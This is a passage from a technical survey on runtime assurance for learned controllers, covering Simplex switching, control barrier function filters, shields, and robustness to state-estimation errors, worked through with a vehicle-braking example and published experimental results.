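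The vehicle also stays safe between checks. No permitted acceleration can increase the reserve d − v²/10 while the vehicle moves towards the obstacle, so if the reserve is not negative at the end of a period, it was not negative earlier in the period.

Miller and colleagues prove this result for any plant with finitely many states and any learned controller. Hobbs and colleagues add that the proof does not get harder as the learned controller gets more complex. They still advise against relying on the checker without any confidence in the controller itself.

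The proof describes a model in which the checker knows the state exactly and the actuators respond at once. For a physical system, the containment argument needs five premises:

1. The state estimate is within its error bound.
2. The fallback can recover from every accepted state.
3. The checker does not fail together with the learned component.
4. The override acts in time.
5. The rules checked cover the harms that matter.

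If the estimate is outside its error bound, the logic may accept a command that takes the vehicle out of the region. If the fallback brakes less strongly than the model assumes, the vehicle may leave the region even after the logic rejects the command. The premise about joint failure matters because the checker has to work when the learned component fails. If both depend on the same camera, an obstacle that the camera misses can lead the learned component to propose a dangerous command and the checker to accept it. At 10 m/s, every 0.1 s of delay reduces the gap by 1 m.

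The induction does not cover the last premise. The proof shows that the vehicle never drives into the obstacle, but a vehicle that brakes suddenly may be hit from behind.

The starting condition can fail too. If the obstacle first comes into view 8 m ahead of a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s, the vehicle is already outside the region, so the induction cannot begin.

### Black-Box Simplex: checking a plan

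Simplex requires engineers to verify the fallback controller before the system runs. Mehmood and colleagues' Black-Box Simplex replaces this verification with a check during operation. Its fallback, a backup planner, may itself be a neural network and may make mistakes.

At every check, the learned controller proposes a command, and the backup planner adds further commands that should bring the system to safety. The decision logic simulates the whole sequence. If every state is safe and the last command can continue forever without harm, the logic stores the sequence and carries out the first command. If the sequence fails the test or the test takes too long, the logic continues with the sequence it stored earlier.

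Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, 11.5 m from the obstacle. The learned controller proposes 2 m/s², and the planner adds twenty commands of −5 m/s², one of −2 m/s² and then zero. In simulation, the vehicle stops 8 cm short of the obstacle, so the logic accepts the sequence and lets the vehicle accelerate for 0.1 s. At the next check, the learned controller proposes 2 m/s² again. No sequence that starts with this command can now avoid a collision, so the logic rejects any sequence the planner produces and starts the stored braking commands.

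Mehmood and colleagues prove safety by induction: if the logic starts with a safe sequence and replaces it only with another safe one, it always has a safe sequence for the current state. The proof requires correct decision logic and a correct model of the plant but nothing of the two controllers. Since logic that rejected every proposal would also be safe, they prove a second theorem about how often it interferes. The learned controller keeps control throughout if three conditions hold:

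- It only proposes commands from which the system can recover.
- The planner finds a safe sequence whenever one exists.
- The logic accepts every safe sequence.

Miller and colleagues classify the method as safe only if every safe state is recoverable for the fallback. The proof does not seem to need such a strong condition, because the logic relies on the fallback only in states for which it has a checked sequence.

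In one set of simulations, robots started evenly spaced on a circle with a radius of 10 units and had to cross to the opposite side. The researchers made both controllers unreliable by cutting short their optimisation of the robots' movements. With seven robots, the planner once produced a sequence in which two paths crossed, and the logic used the stored sequence to bring the robots to safety. With twelve robots, the logic rejected ten proposals. All twelve reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart, just above the required 1.7.

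In another set, groups of simulated F-16 aircraft flew towards the centre of a circle. The backup planner used neural networks designed to avoid collisions between two aircraft, so larger groups were outside their intended use. The "original system" in the table consists of these networks without Black-Box Simplex. The required separation for Black-Box Simplex was 1,500 feet.

| Aircraft | Closest distance, original system | Closest distance, Black-Box Simplex |
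|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The case with four aircraft shows why a larger separation is not always better. Both systems were safe, but the original one sent the aircraft on much longer detours.

These results depend on an accurate model. A margin of half a foot would mean little for real aircraft, whose motion differs from any simulation. Mehmood and colleagues also measured the computing time needed to allow for uncertainty, but only for the robots. Computing all the positions that seven robots might reach took 1.5 milliseconds with sensor errors and 2 milliseconds with random disturbances.

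The aircraft model is slower. On a laptop, it simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. At that speed, a laptop simulating 15 aircraft one after another could look only about 7 s ahead in the 2 s between decisions, but the aircraft took almost a minute to reach the centre. A slow check does not make the system unsafe, because the logic can fall back on its stored sequence, but the logic then overrides the learned controller more often.

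Certified Control, a related design by Jackson and colleagues, requires the main controller to supply evidence that its action is safe. The monitor checks this evidence before forwarding the action (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023, *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving*). The monitor can therefore be simpler than one that has to find the evidence itself.

### Filtering with a control barrier function

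A filter needs a rule that tells it how far to change a command. Control barrier functions provide one. Let h be a function of the state that is positive inside the recoverable region and zero on its boundary. To stay in the region, the system must not let h fall any further once it reaches zero. A rule that acted only on the boundary would come too late in practice, so the usual condition also limits how fast h may fall before that:

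h′ ≥ −γh.

The rate constant γ determines how quickly the system may approach the boundary. If the condition holds at all times, h never falls below its starting value times exp(−γt), so it never becomes negative.

For the vehicle, let h = d − v²/10. Since d′ = −v and v′ = a,

h′ = −v − va/5.

With γ = 1 per second, the condition becomes −v − va/5 ≥ −h. Solving for the acceleration gives

a ≤ 5(h/v − 1).

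At 10 m/s and a gap of 15 m, h is 5 m and the vehicle has to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. At a gap of 20 m, it may hold its speed but not accelerate, and from 24 m it may accelerate at the full 2 m/s². On the boundary of the region, where h = 0, the condition requires full braking.

The filter chooses the permitted command closest to the learned controller's proposal. When acceleration is the only command, it takes the smaller of the proposed value and the limit. With several commands and conditions, it must solve a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program, at every check.

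The guarantee holds only if the condition keeps the system in the region and there is always a command that meets the condition. In the example, full braking always meets it, as long as the vehicle starts in the region and the brakes deliver 5 m/s². Hobbs and colleagues say the main difficulty of the method is finding a large enough region in which some command always meets the condition.

The choice of h also matters. If h were the gap d, its rate of change would be −v, which does not contain the acceleration a, so the condition would not limit a. Researchers have developed higher-order barrier functions for such cases, which also use the rate at which h′ changes.

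The derivation assumes that the filter acts continuously, but a real filter holds each command until the next check. If the vehicle is stationary 5 mm from the obstacle, h is not changing, so the condition permits full acceleration. In the next 0.1 s the vehicle would travel 10 mm, so it hits the obstacle. A small buffer prevents this, as does a discrete-time version of the condition, which tests the next state as Simplex does.

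### Shields for discrete actions

A shield does the same job for a system that chooses from a list of actions. In each state, it allows only actions that lead to a state from which the system can still stay safe. Alshiekh and colleagues introduced the method for reinforcement learning in 2018. Developers can use a shield during and after training.

A simplified version of the vehicle shows how to compute one. Suppose the vehicle's speed is always 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. In each step, it raises its speed by 1, lowers it by 1 or keeps it the same, and then moves at the new speed.

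First, the algorithm deletes every state in which all actions lead to an immediate collision. These are speed 3 with a gap of 0 or 1 cells and speed 2 with a gap of 0. It then deletes every state in which all actions lead to a collision or a deleted state. At speed 3 with a gap of 2 cells, only braking avoids an immediate collision, but it leads to speed 2 with a gap of 0, so the algorithm deletes the speed 3 state too. No other states meet the condition, and the shield blocks every action that leads from a remaining state to a collision or a deleted state. At speed 2 with a gap of 4 cells, for example, it blocks acceleration, which would lead to speed 3 with a gap of 1, but lets the learned controller brake or hold its speed.

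If the obstacle can also move, the calculation becomes a game against the environment. The algorithm keeps a state only if at least one action keeps the vehicle safe whatever the obstacle does next. Unlike Simplex, it does not need a fallback controller in advance, because it searches for any sequence of actions that keeps the vehicle safe.

The main limitation of a shield is the number of states it must cover. If engineers divide the gap into 500 steps and the speed into 300, there are 150,000 states. A second vehicle with the same two variables raises this to 22.5 billion. Miller and colleagues also point out that computing a shield requires a model of the plant. If developers add the shield only after training, the learned controller is not guaranteed to get the best results possible under the new restrictions.

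### Switching and filtering compared

Suppose the vehicle starts 20 m from the obstacle, moving at 10 m/s, and the learned controller always commands it to hold its current speed. The table compares the results of a switching checker with those of a continuously acting filter that uses γ = 1 per second.

| Time (s) | Switching: gap, speed | Switching: braking | Filtering: gap, speed | Filtering: braking |
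|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 m, 10 m/s | 0 | 20 m, 10 m/s | 0 |
| 1 | 10 m, 10 m/s | 5 m/s² | 10.6 m, 8.3 m/s | 2.8 m/s² |
| 2 | 2.5 m, 5 m/s | 5 m/s² | 3.9 m, 5.0 m/s | 3.6 m/s² |
| 3 | 0 m, 0 m/s | 0 | 0.7 m, 1.4 m/s | 3.2 m/s² |

The switching checker does not intervene for a full second, then brakes as hard as it can. The filter intervenes almost immediately, but its braking peaks at about 3.7 m/s². Which is less intrusive depends on whether users mind early interventions more than strong ones.

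The rate constant also affects the comparison. With γ = 10 per second, the filter first limits full acceleration at a gap of 11.4 m, almost exactly where the switching checker rejects it. The filter then has to brake nearly as abruptly as the switching design does.

The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system takes over if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and its designers had to decide how late it should act. Hobbs and colleagues describe a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers concluded from the results that pilots would not consider the automatic manoeuvre a nuisance if it started with less than 1.5 s to spare. The system switches to a single fixed manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft level and pulling up at 5 g. Pilots accepted the system partly because they knew this manoeuvre from their training.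 A filter's changing corrections may be harder for people to anticipate.

Switching can also cause chattering, in which control passes rapidly back and forth. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, 11.40 m from the obstacle, and the learned controller keeps proposing to accelerate at 2 m/s². The checker rejects the first proposal and brakes for 0.1 s. The vehicle is then slow enough for the checker to accept the next proposal, but after 0.1 s of acceleration the checker has to brake again. Passengers feel full braking, acceleration and full braking again within 0.3 s.

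Engineers can prevent this by keeping the fallback in control until a separate release condition is met. The F-16 system holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground. In the automated delivery vehicle that Aniculaesei and colleagues built, only a human safety driver can release the emergency brake. The drawback is that the fallback stays in control for longer than safety requires.

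#### An experiment with spacecraft

In *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) tested both methods on the same task. In simulation, a 12 kg spacecraft approached another from almost 10 km away. The approaching spacecraft had to stay below 10 m/s in each direction and slow down as it came closer, to about 0.6 m/s at 100 m. The main controller, which ignored these limits, was conventional rather than learned, but the checkers used no information about how it worked.

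The researchers built four checkers by pairing either switching or filtering with either an explicit or an implicit region. All four kept the spacecraft within its limits. The table gives each checker's average computing time over 100 simulations as a multiple of the fastest checker's time.

| Checker | Computing time | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit switching | 1.00 | Held the spacecraft at the limit |
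| Explicit filtering | 3.25 | Intervened earlier and never reached the limit |
| Implicit switching | 11.31 | Chattered |
| Implicit filtering | 13.33 | Looked the same as explicit filtering |

Computing time depended more on how the checker defined the region than on whether it switched or filtered. Switching took about eleven times as long when the checker simulated the fallback instead of using a known region. With a known region, filtering took about three times as long as switching.

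Dunlap and colleagues recommend explicit regions where engineers can define them and switching where computing power is limited. They prefer filtering for physical tests and regular operation because it interferes less and works better with several limits at once. In their version of explicit switching, the designers had to decide which limit took priority if the spacecraft was about to break more than one.

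The experiment does not test how the checkers perform when there are errors in their equations, because they used the same equations as the spacecraft simulation. The implicit checkers also checked only 5 s ahead, and safety over 5 s does not by itself prove safety for the rest of the approach.

Such checkers take computing time and, according to *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), are also difficult for engineers to write by hand, especially filters with implicit regions or higher-order barrier functions. The programme's team therefore built a Python framework for creating them.

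#### Regions that are too cautious

Switching and filtering can restrict the learned controller more than necessary if the recoverable region is too small. Even an exact region can be too restrictive, because it contains only states from which the fallback can recover. Miller and colleagues give an example in which the learned controller always returns safely from a state that the fallback cannot recover from. A Simplex checker never lets the system enter that state, so it never uses the learned controller.

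They tried to reduce this problem by training a neural network to decide when to switch. In simulated cruise control, the trained network let the untrusted controller drive 54% to 72% of the time, compared with 12% to 19% for a checker based on reachability. When vehicles also had to avoid a fixed obstacle, the reachability checker did better, letting the untrusted controller drive 76% to 78% of the time, compared with 49% to 54% for the network.

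The trained network broke no safety rule in these tests. The reachability checker allowed violations in one of three cruise-control variants, and a checker based on simple simulation allowed them in two. These violations are puzzling because both checkers used a recoverable region calculated from a formula. One possible explanation is that the vehicle started outside the region in those variants. The proof applies to the best possible switching rule, but training does not guarantee that the network has found that rule, so using the network would put another unverified component in the checker.

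#### When the model is wrong

Suppose the road is wet and the brakes can slow the vehicle by at most 2.5 m/s², but the checker is still set for 5 m/s². In the run from 20 m, the switching checker starts braking at 10 m, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at 7.1 m/s. With the filter, the impact speed is 4.1 m/s. The filter does better only because it starts braking earlier. With γ = 10 per second, the filter's impact speed would be about 6.8 m/s. A larger buffer would also reduce the switching checker's impact speed.

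A filter can also fail because no available command satisfies its condition. If the filter used the correct braking limit of 2.5 m/s² but still used h = d − v²/10, no command would satisfy the condition at 10 m/s once the gap fell below 15 m. Mehmood and colleagues mention that the software may also fail to find a good solution to a difficult optimisation problem. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend a fallback controller for filters as well, although an explicit filter does not need one in theory. Outside the region, a switching checker simply keeps applying the fallback. This may not prevent the collision, but the vehicle at least brakes fully.

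### The ASTM standard

ASTM F3269 is a standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft. Its first edition appeared in 2017, and Cofer based the taxiing demonstrator on it. The standard follows the Simplex design. It allows an aircraft to use a complex function that developers cannot certify by the usual methods, if a monitor watches the aircraft and can switch to a recovery function. Developers must then verify the monitor, the switching logic and the recovery functions instead. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the second edition also makes it possible to use filters.

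The standard allows for several recovery functions, such as ones for avoiding the ground, other aircraft and prohibited airspace. Each may be safe on its own, but they can conflict when the aircraft is about to break two limits at once. A combined system can look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both, though Hobbs and colleagues note that it costs much more and takes longer to develop. Separate functions are easier to verify, but the switching logic must choose between them. In one such design, the logic deals with the most urgent danger first, so an aircraft might enter prohibited airspace to avoid hitting the ground.

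## Staying safe when the state estimate is wrong

The first premise of the containment argument is that the state estimate stays within its error bound. Suppose the checker makes no allowance for errors. The estimate puts the vehicle 13 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, but it is actually 11.5 m away at 10.5 m/s. The vehicle needs 11.03 m to stop, so full braking would still prevent a collision. The learned controller proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², and the switching checker accepts because the estimated gap is above its 11.41 m threshold. After 0.1 s, the vehicle is 10.44 m from the obstacle and needs 11.45 m to stop. Even if it then brakes fully, it hits the obstacle at about 3.2 m/s.

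A filter that uses the same wrong estimate also fails, but less abruptly. With γ = 1 per second, it requires braking of 3.5 m/s² for the estimated state, but the true state requires 4.8 m/s². If the errors persist and the learned controller keeps commanding forward motion, the filter lets the estimated gap shrink towards zero, and the vehicle reaches the obstacle while the estimated gap is still 1.5 m.

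If engineers know that the estimated gap is off by at most 1.5 m and the estimated speed by at most 0.5 m/s, the checker can test the worst state consistent with the estimate. At an estimated 10 m/s, the vehicle may actually be travelling at 10.5 m/s. During 0.1 s of full acceleration it then covers 1.06 m and reaches 10.7 m/s, and it needs another 11.45 m to stop. Adding the possible gap error of 1.5 m moves the switching point from 11.41 m to 14.01 m. At 30 m/s the same errors would add 4.6 m rather than 2.6 m, because a given speed error adds more stopping distance at higher speeds. The induction behind the containment argument then holds again, as long as the errors stay within their bounds.

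### Measurement-robust barrier functions

A filter can allow for the worst case in its barrier condition, which limits how fast h may fall. Dean and colleagues do this with a measurement-robust control barrier function. The filter evaluates the condition at the estimate and subtracts an extra term:

ĥ′ − ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃|a|) ≥ −γĥ.

Here ĥ and ĥ′ are the values of h and its rate of change at the estimated state, and ε is the largest possible distance between the estimate and the true state. L₁ bounds how steeply the part of h′ that does not depend on the command varies with the state. L₂ does the same for γh, and L₃ for the factor that multiplies the command. If the estimate meets this stricter condition, the true state meets the ordinary one.

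For the vehicle, with h = d − v²/10, γ = 1 per second and speeds up to 12 m/s, the constants are L₁ = 1, L₂ = 2.6 and L₃ = 0.2. The errors of 1.5 m and 0.5 m/s combine to ε = √(1.5² + 0.5²) = 1.58. The table gives the smallest estimated gap at which each condition permits a command when the estimated speed is 10 m/s. In the "exact worst case" column, the ordinary condition must hold for every state within the error bounds.

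| Command | No allowance for error | Exact worst case | Measurement-robust function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 24.0 m | 27.2 m | 30.3 m |
| Hold speed | 20.0 m | 23.0 m | 25.7 m |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 10.0 m | 12.5 m | 17.3 m |

The measurement-robust function requires a larger safety margin than the exact worst case because it allows for every part of the condition changing at its steepest rate in the harmful direction. This simplification means the filter solves a convex optimisation problem, which computers can do quickly.

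In the last row, where the estimated gap is 15 m, full braking would keep the vehicle safe, but no available command meets the measurement-robust condition. The theorem does not cover this case because it places no limit on the size of commands. In practice, engineers let the filter violate the condition at a high penalty so that it always returns a command, but the guarantee does not hold when the condition is violated.

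The term L₃|a| also tightens the condition as commands get larger, and below an estimated 1.58 m/s, braking harder makes the condition harder to meet. The condition uses only the combined bound of 1.58, so it allows for a speed error of 1.58 m/s and for a vehicle that is already stationary, although the actual speed error is at most 0.5 m/s. Even at an estimated standstill, the condition requires a gap of 5.7 m, although the gap error is at most 1.5 m.

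The guarantee requires that engineers know ε, that the constants L₁, L₂ and L₃ exist, and that each measurement determines the state uniquely, without random noise. A single camera image may determine the gap but not the speed, so the measurement would also need to contain information about motion.

Dean and colleagues also use the condition in reverse to find how much error a learned perception system may have. If the vehicle must be able to hold 10 m/s at an estimated gap of 22 m, then 3.6ε can be at most 2, so ε can be at most 0.56. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Cosner, Singletary and colleagues combined the method with a fallback controller's recoverable region and tested it on a real Segway with an onboard stereo camera.

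Using a single error bound for all conditions makes the vehicle overly cautious. If the gap error is at most 1.5 m in clear weather but can reach 10 m in fog, a fixed bound has to be 10 m. At 10 m/s, the switching checker would then reject full acceleration whenever the estimated gap was below 22.5 m, even on a clear day. A smaller bound would let the vehicle drive normally in clear weather but would not protect it in fog.

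### Margins that change with the situation

*ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) increases the margin when the perception network is more uncertain. The method uses calibration data with known true states to compare the network's actual errors with its uncertainty scores. The constant r is the largest ratio of error to score in that data. During operation, the filter multiplies r by the current measurement's score and uses the result as ε in the measurement-robust condition. If r is 0.3 m per unit of score, an increase in the score from 5 to 12 would raise the margin from 1.5 m to 3.6 m and move the vehicle's switching point from 14.01 m to 16.1 m.

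The score was computed in two ways. The first uses an ensemble of five networks with different random starting weights and measures how much their outputs differ. The second, SCOD, needs only one network and compares its behaviour on a new input with a stored summary of its behaviour on the training data.

In one simulation, a small racing car had to drive around an obstacle using laser scans. Yun and Azizan trained its network on circles with a radius of at most 0.5 m, then tested it on squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 m. The table gives the results of 1,000 runs for each filter.

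| Filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided | Time with true distance inside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% | – |
| Adaptive, SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% | 20.6% |
| Adaptive, ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% | 70.3% |

Both adaptive filters prevented every collision, but the ensemble's margins were so large that the car got stuck in two thirds of its runs. With SCOD, the true distance lay outside the margin almost 80% of the time (last column), so a valid error bound cannot explain the lack of collisions. Some of these errors may have been harmless, because underestimating the distance makes the car more careful, but the figures do not separate them from dangerous ones.

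The calculation of r has a related weakness. Some calibration examples have a very low uncertainty score but a noticeable error, which makes the ratio of error to score very large. Yun and Azizan remove examples whose scores are far from the average. When these examples were included, r for distance more than doubled and the share of SCOD runs that reached the goal fell from 96.1% to 28.3%. However, the removed examples include cases of low uncertainty and noticeable error, which a safety margin has to guard against.

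In another simulation, a four-legged robot used a camera in fog-like conditions that its network had not seen in training. The robot collided in 97 of 100 runs with the standard filter and in none with either adaptive filter. It had no goal to reach, so the test does not show whether it could have done anything useful with the adaptive filters.

#### Learning the margin

Another approach, from *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026), keeps the error bound but learns how much margin the bound requires in each state. It is motivated by a steering problem. Suppose a robot is heading for a post, and its position estimate is too uncertain to tell whether the post is slightly to its left or to its right. Steering left takes the robot away from the post in one case and towards it in the other. A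 filter that requires one command to be safe for every possible state may therefore stop the robot in front of the post. A filter that checks the safety condition only at the estimate and adds a margin lets the robot steer to one side, but the robot may hit the post if the error is large.

Their drift-measurement-robust function takes the worst case over the error bounds for the part of the condition that does not depend on the command, but uses the estimate for the part that does. For the vehicle, this permits full acceleration at 10 m/s from an estimated gap of 27.0 m, compared with 27.2 m in the exact worst case. The 0.2 m difference comes from using the estimated speed to predict the effect of the command, which is the only step where the guarantee can fail. Once the filter has chosen a command, it can calculate the largest possible error in this prediction. If the condition holds by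 at least that margin, the command is safe for every state within the bounds. The condition is less likely to hold by that margin when the robot does not know which side of the post it is on, because the possible error is then large.

Their other design replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network that takes the estimate and the error bound and outputs a margin. The network first learns to imitate the calculated margins, then trains on simulated runs with penalties for unsafe states, changes to the controller's commands and large margins. This makes the filter faster and less cautious, but the filter has no formal guarantee and now contains an unverified learned component.

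Rober and colleagues tested both designs on a simulated quadrotor with twelve state variables, which had to fly around an obstacle with a radius of 0.25 m. They compared the designs with several other methods, including a robust barrier function from *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025). Engineers must set that function's parameters, but they do not need to know the size of the error. The table gives results from 1,000 runs per filter at one of the higher error levels.

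| Filter | Unsafe runs | Runs out of time | Average time to goal | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.7% | 0% | 4.50 s | 0.47 ms |
| Robust function, weak setting | 15.5% | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.51 ms |
| Robust function, strong setting | 3.8% | 0% | 4.54 s | 0.59 ms |
| One command safe for all possible states | 0% | 2.0% | 4.68 s | 45.28 ms |
| Drift-measurement-robust | 0% | 0% | 4.58 s | 2.27 ms |
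| Learned margin | 0% | 0% | 4.56 s | 0.57 ms |

Not knowing the size of the error hurts performance. The weak setting was safe at a lower error level but hardly better than the standard filter at this one. Both new designs avoided unsafe runs without leaving the quadrotor stuck, but they received the correct error bound in every run.

The same was true in a test with a real four-legged robot. The robot's position estimate understated the distance it had walked by up to 18%. The researchers added a sideways error of 15 cm and set the error bound to cover both. The learned filter kept the robot safe in all ten runs, while the standard filter did so in seven of ten. If the two filters were equally good, there would still be about a one in ten chance that all three collisions happened with the standard one.

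### Shrinking the recoverable region

Barrier conditions with margins may demand more braking than the vehicle can provide. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by building the safety condition around a fallback controller that respects the actuators' limits. The checker simulates the fallback from the estimated state, calculates how far the true path could lie from the simulated one, and requires the whole simulated path to stay safe by at least that distance.

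In the obstacle example, the simulated vehicle brakes from 10 m/s and stops after 2 s and 10 m. At the start, the true gap may be 1.5 m smaller than the estimate, and the true speed 0.5 m/s higher. The speed error adds up to 0.5 m to the gap error every second, so the gap error can reach 2.5 m by the time the simulated vehicle stops. The real vehicle may still be rolling at 0.5 m/s at that point and need another 2.5 cm to stop. The simulated vehicle must therefore stop at least 2.53 m short of the obstacle.

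This defines a smaller version of the recoverable region. At 10 m/s it contains estimated gaps of at least 12.53 m, compared with 10 m when the true state is known. If the estimate lies in the smaller region, the true state lies in the original one, because the vehicle can stop in time even from the worst state that fits the estimate. The fallback therefore always has a safe command within the braking limit. The checker can let the learned controller act as long as the estimate stays in the smaller region. If the optimisation finds no suitable command, the fallback takes over.

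For a general linear plant, the distance between the true and simulated paths after τ seconds is at most

δ(τ) = δ₀‖exp(Aτ)‖,

where δ₀ is the current error bound and A describes the plant in continuous time. The formula combines gap and speed errors into one number, so it is more cautious than the calculation above. For the vehicle it gives 3.8 m after 2 s instead of 2.5 m. As the observer takes more measurements, δ₀ can shrink and the checker becomes less restrictive.

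Nonlinear plants are harder because the general bound grows exponentially with the time the fallback needs. At a growth rate of 1 per second, an error could become 20 times larger in 3 s. Van Wijk and colleagues give a tighter bound for fallbacks under which nearby paths approach each other.

The proof requires measurement noise with a known limit, an observer with a known error bound and an exact model of the plant. The fallback must also keep the system in its final safe set, such as standing still, while using state estimates. On a wet road the model is no longer exact, so the proof does not apply.

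In a simulation similar to the obstacle example, the observer measured only position, and the filter kept the system within its limits. This simulation left out a term that the theorem requires, so it illustrates the method but does not exactly meet the conditions of the proof. In a second simulation, a spacecraft had to keep its rotation rate below 0.1 radians per second. A filter that treated the estimate as the true state broke this limit, but the new filter did not.

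### Perception contracts

All these methods need an error bound that someone has to obtain for the perception network. A perception contract states what the network may output in each true state. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a map M from each state x to a set of permitted outputs M(x). It has to meet two conditions for a chosen invariant set and range of environments:

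- Conformance: in every state of the invariant set and every environment in the range, the network's actual output lies in M(x).
- Correctness: whichever permitted output the controller receives, its command keeps the system in the invariant set.

Suppose a contract permits gap readings within 1.5 m of the truth, and the speed is exactly 10 m/s. The network conforms if no reading is further off in any of the listed weather conditions. A vehicle that holds its speed for another 0.1 s needs a true gap of at least 11 m. A controller that starts full braking when the reading falls below 11 m is not correct under this contract, because the true gap could be 9.5 m when the reading is 11 m. A controller that starts full braking at a reading of 12.5 m is correct. Permitting a larger error makes it easier for the network to conform but harder for the controller to be correct.

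During operation, the system knows the reading but not the true state, so it has to use the contract in reverse. The preimage of a reading y is the set of all states in which the contract permits y:

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}.

A reading of 12.5 m has a preimage of 11 to 14 m. Miao and colleagues choose the riskiest state in the preimage, here 11 m, and pass it to the controller instead of the reading. They ignore states outside the invariant set, where there may be no command that keeps the system safe.

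They prove that the corrected system stays in the invariant set under two main conditions. The network must satisfy the contract, and any command that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one. The second condition is plausible for braking towards an obstacle, since a vehicle that can stop within 11 m can also stop within 14 m. It is harder to meet when the vehicle must steer, because the correct direction may differ between the possible states.

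#### The cruise-control study

Miao and colleagues tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA. A car had to follow its lane and keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. One network detected that vehicle, another detected the lane, and a depth camera supplied distances. The 54 scenarios combined three roads, three controllers and six weather conditions, one clear and five with fog and rain.

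The preimages were built from 5,000 pairs of true states and network outputs, collected during three hours of simulated driving. A Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random variables, was trained on 80% of these pairs. Running the Bayesian network repeatedly on the same reading gives a set of possible true states, which serves as the preimage.

When the controllers received the true state, all 54 scenarios were safe. With the perception networks, the 9 scenarios in clear weather were safe, but the car collided or left its lane in all 45 scenarios in fog and rain. The correction made 33 of these 45 scenarios (73%) safe and caused no failures in the 9 clear-weather scenarios. In those 33 scenarios, the car took 2.8% longer on average than it did with the true state.

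The other 12 failed because the learned preimage did not always contain the true state. The riskiest state in the set then understated the real risk, and the proof no longer applied. On test data from new scenarios, the preimage contained the true state 91.2% of the time. At ten readings a second, a failure rate of 8.8% would mean almost one wrong preimage per second. A single wrong preimage does not necessarily cause an accident, because the next reading may correct it in time.

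Nine of the 12 failures occurred with one steering controller and none with another, although both used the same perception networks and preimages. A controller that reacts gently to errors may therefore compensate for some violations of the contract. The short delay is encouraging, but it was achieved with the same sets that were too small in the 12 failures. Larger sets would probably have recovered more scenarios and slowed the car down more.

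### When the obstacle is missing from the estimate

The methods above assume that the system has detected the obstacle but may be wrong about where it is. In one of the rain and fog scenes that Miao and colleagues show, the network does not detect the vehicle ahead, so the checker has no estimated gap from which to subtract a margin. If the system measures the gap to a wall 60 m behind the obstacle, the margin would have to be at least 60 m to help, and the vehicle would have to stay that far away from everything.

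A contract has the same problem. If the network sometimes reports an empty road when there is an obstacle 10 m ahead, the preimage of "empty road" must include that state. A vehicle that plans for the riskiest state in the preimage would then have to assume an obstacle close ahead whenever the network reports an empty road, so it could never drive. Leaving that state out of the preimage would let the vehicle drive, but the network would no longer conform to the contract.

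Engineers can avoid this only by showing that the network never misses an obstacle within a certain distance. If it detects every obstacle within 40 m and the estimate contains none, the nearest obstacle is more than 40 m away, and the vehicle can safely travel at up to 19.5 m/s. If fog reduces the detection distance to 15 m, the limit falls to 11.8 m/s. But if the network cannot recognise an obstacle at any distance, no speed above zero is safe, and the vehicle needs another source of information, such as a second, independent obstacle detector.

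The simulations by Yun and Azizan do not test missed obstacles. Their networks always output the distance and direction of one obstacle, so they could get its position wrong but could not fail to detect it. Rober and colleagues likewise gave their filters the position of every obstacle, and the only error was in the robot's own position.

#### Estimating the bound from data

Engineers may not need an absolute bound, because they can estimate from data how often errors exceed a given size. Conformal prediction does this without assumptions about how the network works. Engineers measure the network's error on a set of calibration examples and choose a limit that only a small share of the errors exceed. With 999 examples and a permitted failure rate of 1%, the limit is the 990th smallest error. If a new example comes from the same distribution as the calibration data, its error has at least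 a 99% chance of staying within the limit.

This guarantee is weaker than the containment argument requires. At ten readings a second, a failure rate of 1% means one reading outside the limit every 10 s on average. Guaranteeing a lower rate requires more data. With 5,000 examples, as many as Miao and colleagues collected, the lowest rate the method can guarantee is about 1 in 5,000, or one failure every eight minutes. Failures also tend to come in groups, because a network that misses an obstacle in one image will probably miss it in the next. At 10 m/s, a vehicle that misses an obstacle for 2 s gets 20 m closer to it.

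The failure rate is also an average over the conditions in the calibration data. Suppose 95% of the examples come from clear weather and 5% from fog. If the limit fails for 0.1% of the clear images, it can fail for 18% of the foggy ones and still meet the overall target of 1%. Engineers can calibrate separately for fog if they have enough foggy examples and the vehicle can tell when it is in fog.

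An obstacle that the network misses has no finite distance error. If misses make up more than 1% of the calibration examples, the method returns an infinite limit, which is valid but useless. If they make up less than 1%, they count towards the permitted failures and the limit may still be 1.5 m, so a finite limit does not mean that the network detects every obstacle.

The probability may not hold outside the conditions that engineers sampled. Yun and Azizan make this point about conformal prediction and therefore use the largest ratio in their calibration data instead of a chosen percentile, but new data could contain a larger ratio. Miao and colleagues similarly expect any method that learns preimages from data to produce some that leave out the true state. A statistical bound can support the first premise at a stated failure rate only while the vehicle stays in conditions like those in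 the data, so the vehicle also needs a way to detect when it has left them.

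## Judging whether the learned component can be trusted now

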